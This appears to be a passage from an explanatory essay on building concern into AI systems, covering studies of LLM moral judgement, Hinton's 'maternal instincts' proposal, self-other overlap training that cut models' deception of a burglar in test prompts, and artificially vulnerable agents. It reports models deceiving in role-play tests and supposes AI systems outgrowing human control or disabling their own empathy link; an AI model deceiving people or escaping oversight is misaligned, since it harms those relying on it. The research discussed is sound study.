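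*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that people's moral judgements shift a great deal when a case involves a parent instead of a stranger, for example when someone breaks the law to help them. Many models' judgements shifted less, or less consistently. *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025) assigned a model a nationality, religion or ethnic group and asked it how intensely another person felt. Models predicted stronger emotions for members of their assigned group. This complicates any conclusion that models are more impartial than people, although they may have been imitating the bias they predicted a member of that group would have.

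None of the last three studies required a model to help anyone. Tests in which models have to act are newer, and Brazilek and colleagues describe theirs as the first of its kind for animals. To find out whether a model's concern depends on a personal tie, researchers could give it limited time and two requests for help, one from the user's sister and one from a stranger in greater need. They could then give the sister the greater need and see whether the model's choice changed.

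### A mother's instincts

Some researchers want to build concern into AI systems. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that led to today's AI, proposed at a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI systems "maternal instincts". He expects AI systems to become more intelligent than people, and the only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. The mother responds to the baby's cries because she cares about it, so an AI system with similar instincts might keep looking after people even when it no longer had to obey them.

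Hinton admitted he did not know how to do this technically, so there is no result to assess. AI researcher Fei-Fei Li disagreed with the comparison and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Few adults would want a machine to overrule them as often as a good mother overrules her baby.

It is also unclear whose mother the system would be. If every assistant bonded only with its own user, as a ewe does with her lamb, people outside the conversation might fare even worse than they do with sycophantic models. If the system cared for anyone in need, it would protect strangers too, but it would not need a bond with them. Hinton mainly wants the mother to value the child's welfare for its own sake, and his proposal leaves open how a machine could come to do so.

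### Making self and other more alike

*Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different approach that starts from shared feeling. It cites the overlap between kidney donors' responses to their own pain and to a stranger's as one inspiration for training that produces a similar overlap in a language model.

Researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one, "you" plan to steal an object and have to recommend a room to yourself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and you have to recommend a room to Bob. For each pair, they calculated the mean squared difference between the model's activity on the two prompts at one stage of processing, then adjusted the model to reduce it. The model has no reason to mislead itself, so if it treats Bob as it treats itself, it should stop misleading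 Bob.

In the main test, the model plays someone who wants an expensive object, and a burglar called Bob asks which room the object is in. The table shows how often three models sent him to the wrong room.

| Model | Before training | When told to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

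The training also worked in some situations that the prompts had not covered. In a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob, though Mistral still did so nearly every time. To check whether the models could still distinguish themselves from Bob, Carauleanu and colleagues asked them where Bob thought an object was when he had seen it somewhere else. Two models still answered perfectly, and the largest model's accuracy fell from 100 to 95 per cent.

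These effects are large, but they are effects on honesty, not concern. The object in the test may well belong to a third person, and someone who cared about the owner would have good reason to send a burglar to the wrong room. The training prompts also closely resemble the main test. A model that recommends a room to itself will pick the one with the expensive object, so the smaller model in particular may have learned to name that room no matter who asks.

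Even if the training fully succeeded, the difficulty in Simmons's argument would remain, because sharing a person's feeling is not yet concern for that person. Beyond any overlap with the stranger, the donors wanted the stranger to live. Training a model to treat itself and Bob alike also doesn't determine which treatment changes. The model could meet the target by treating Bob as well as it treats itself, or by treating itself as carelessly as it treats Bob.

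### Something to lose

In 2023, Christov-Moore and colleagues recommended building artificially vulnerable machines. Such a machine would have to keep internal conditions, such as its charge or temperature, within safe limits, and would learn to avoid harm to itself. It could then register harm to others as harm to itself.

In 2024 Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man simulated agents that had to keep their own internal state healthy and could help a partner in trouble. Some agents could observe the partner's condition, while for others the partner's poor condition directly worsened their own. Only the second group learned to help. Their helping did not depend on an emotional bond, because the researchers had connected the agents' states without giving them any shared history of affection.

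The result follows partly from the design, since an agent that seeks its own comfort will help a partner whose trouble causes it discomfort. By Batson's definition, this is personal distress, not altruistic motivation. A machine might be able to end its discomfort more easily by switching off the connection between that discomfort and the partner's trouble than by helping. Designers could try to prevent this, but the motive would come from their own design.

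Lim and Yalçin point out that robots can pass on what they learn. One robot might therefore go through the painful experiences and others start from a copy of its memory. The copies would avoid that pain, but another's harm would affect them only if they were vulnerable themselves, so each would still have a reason to protect itself first.
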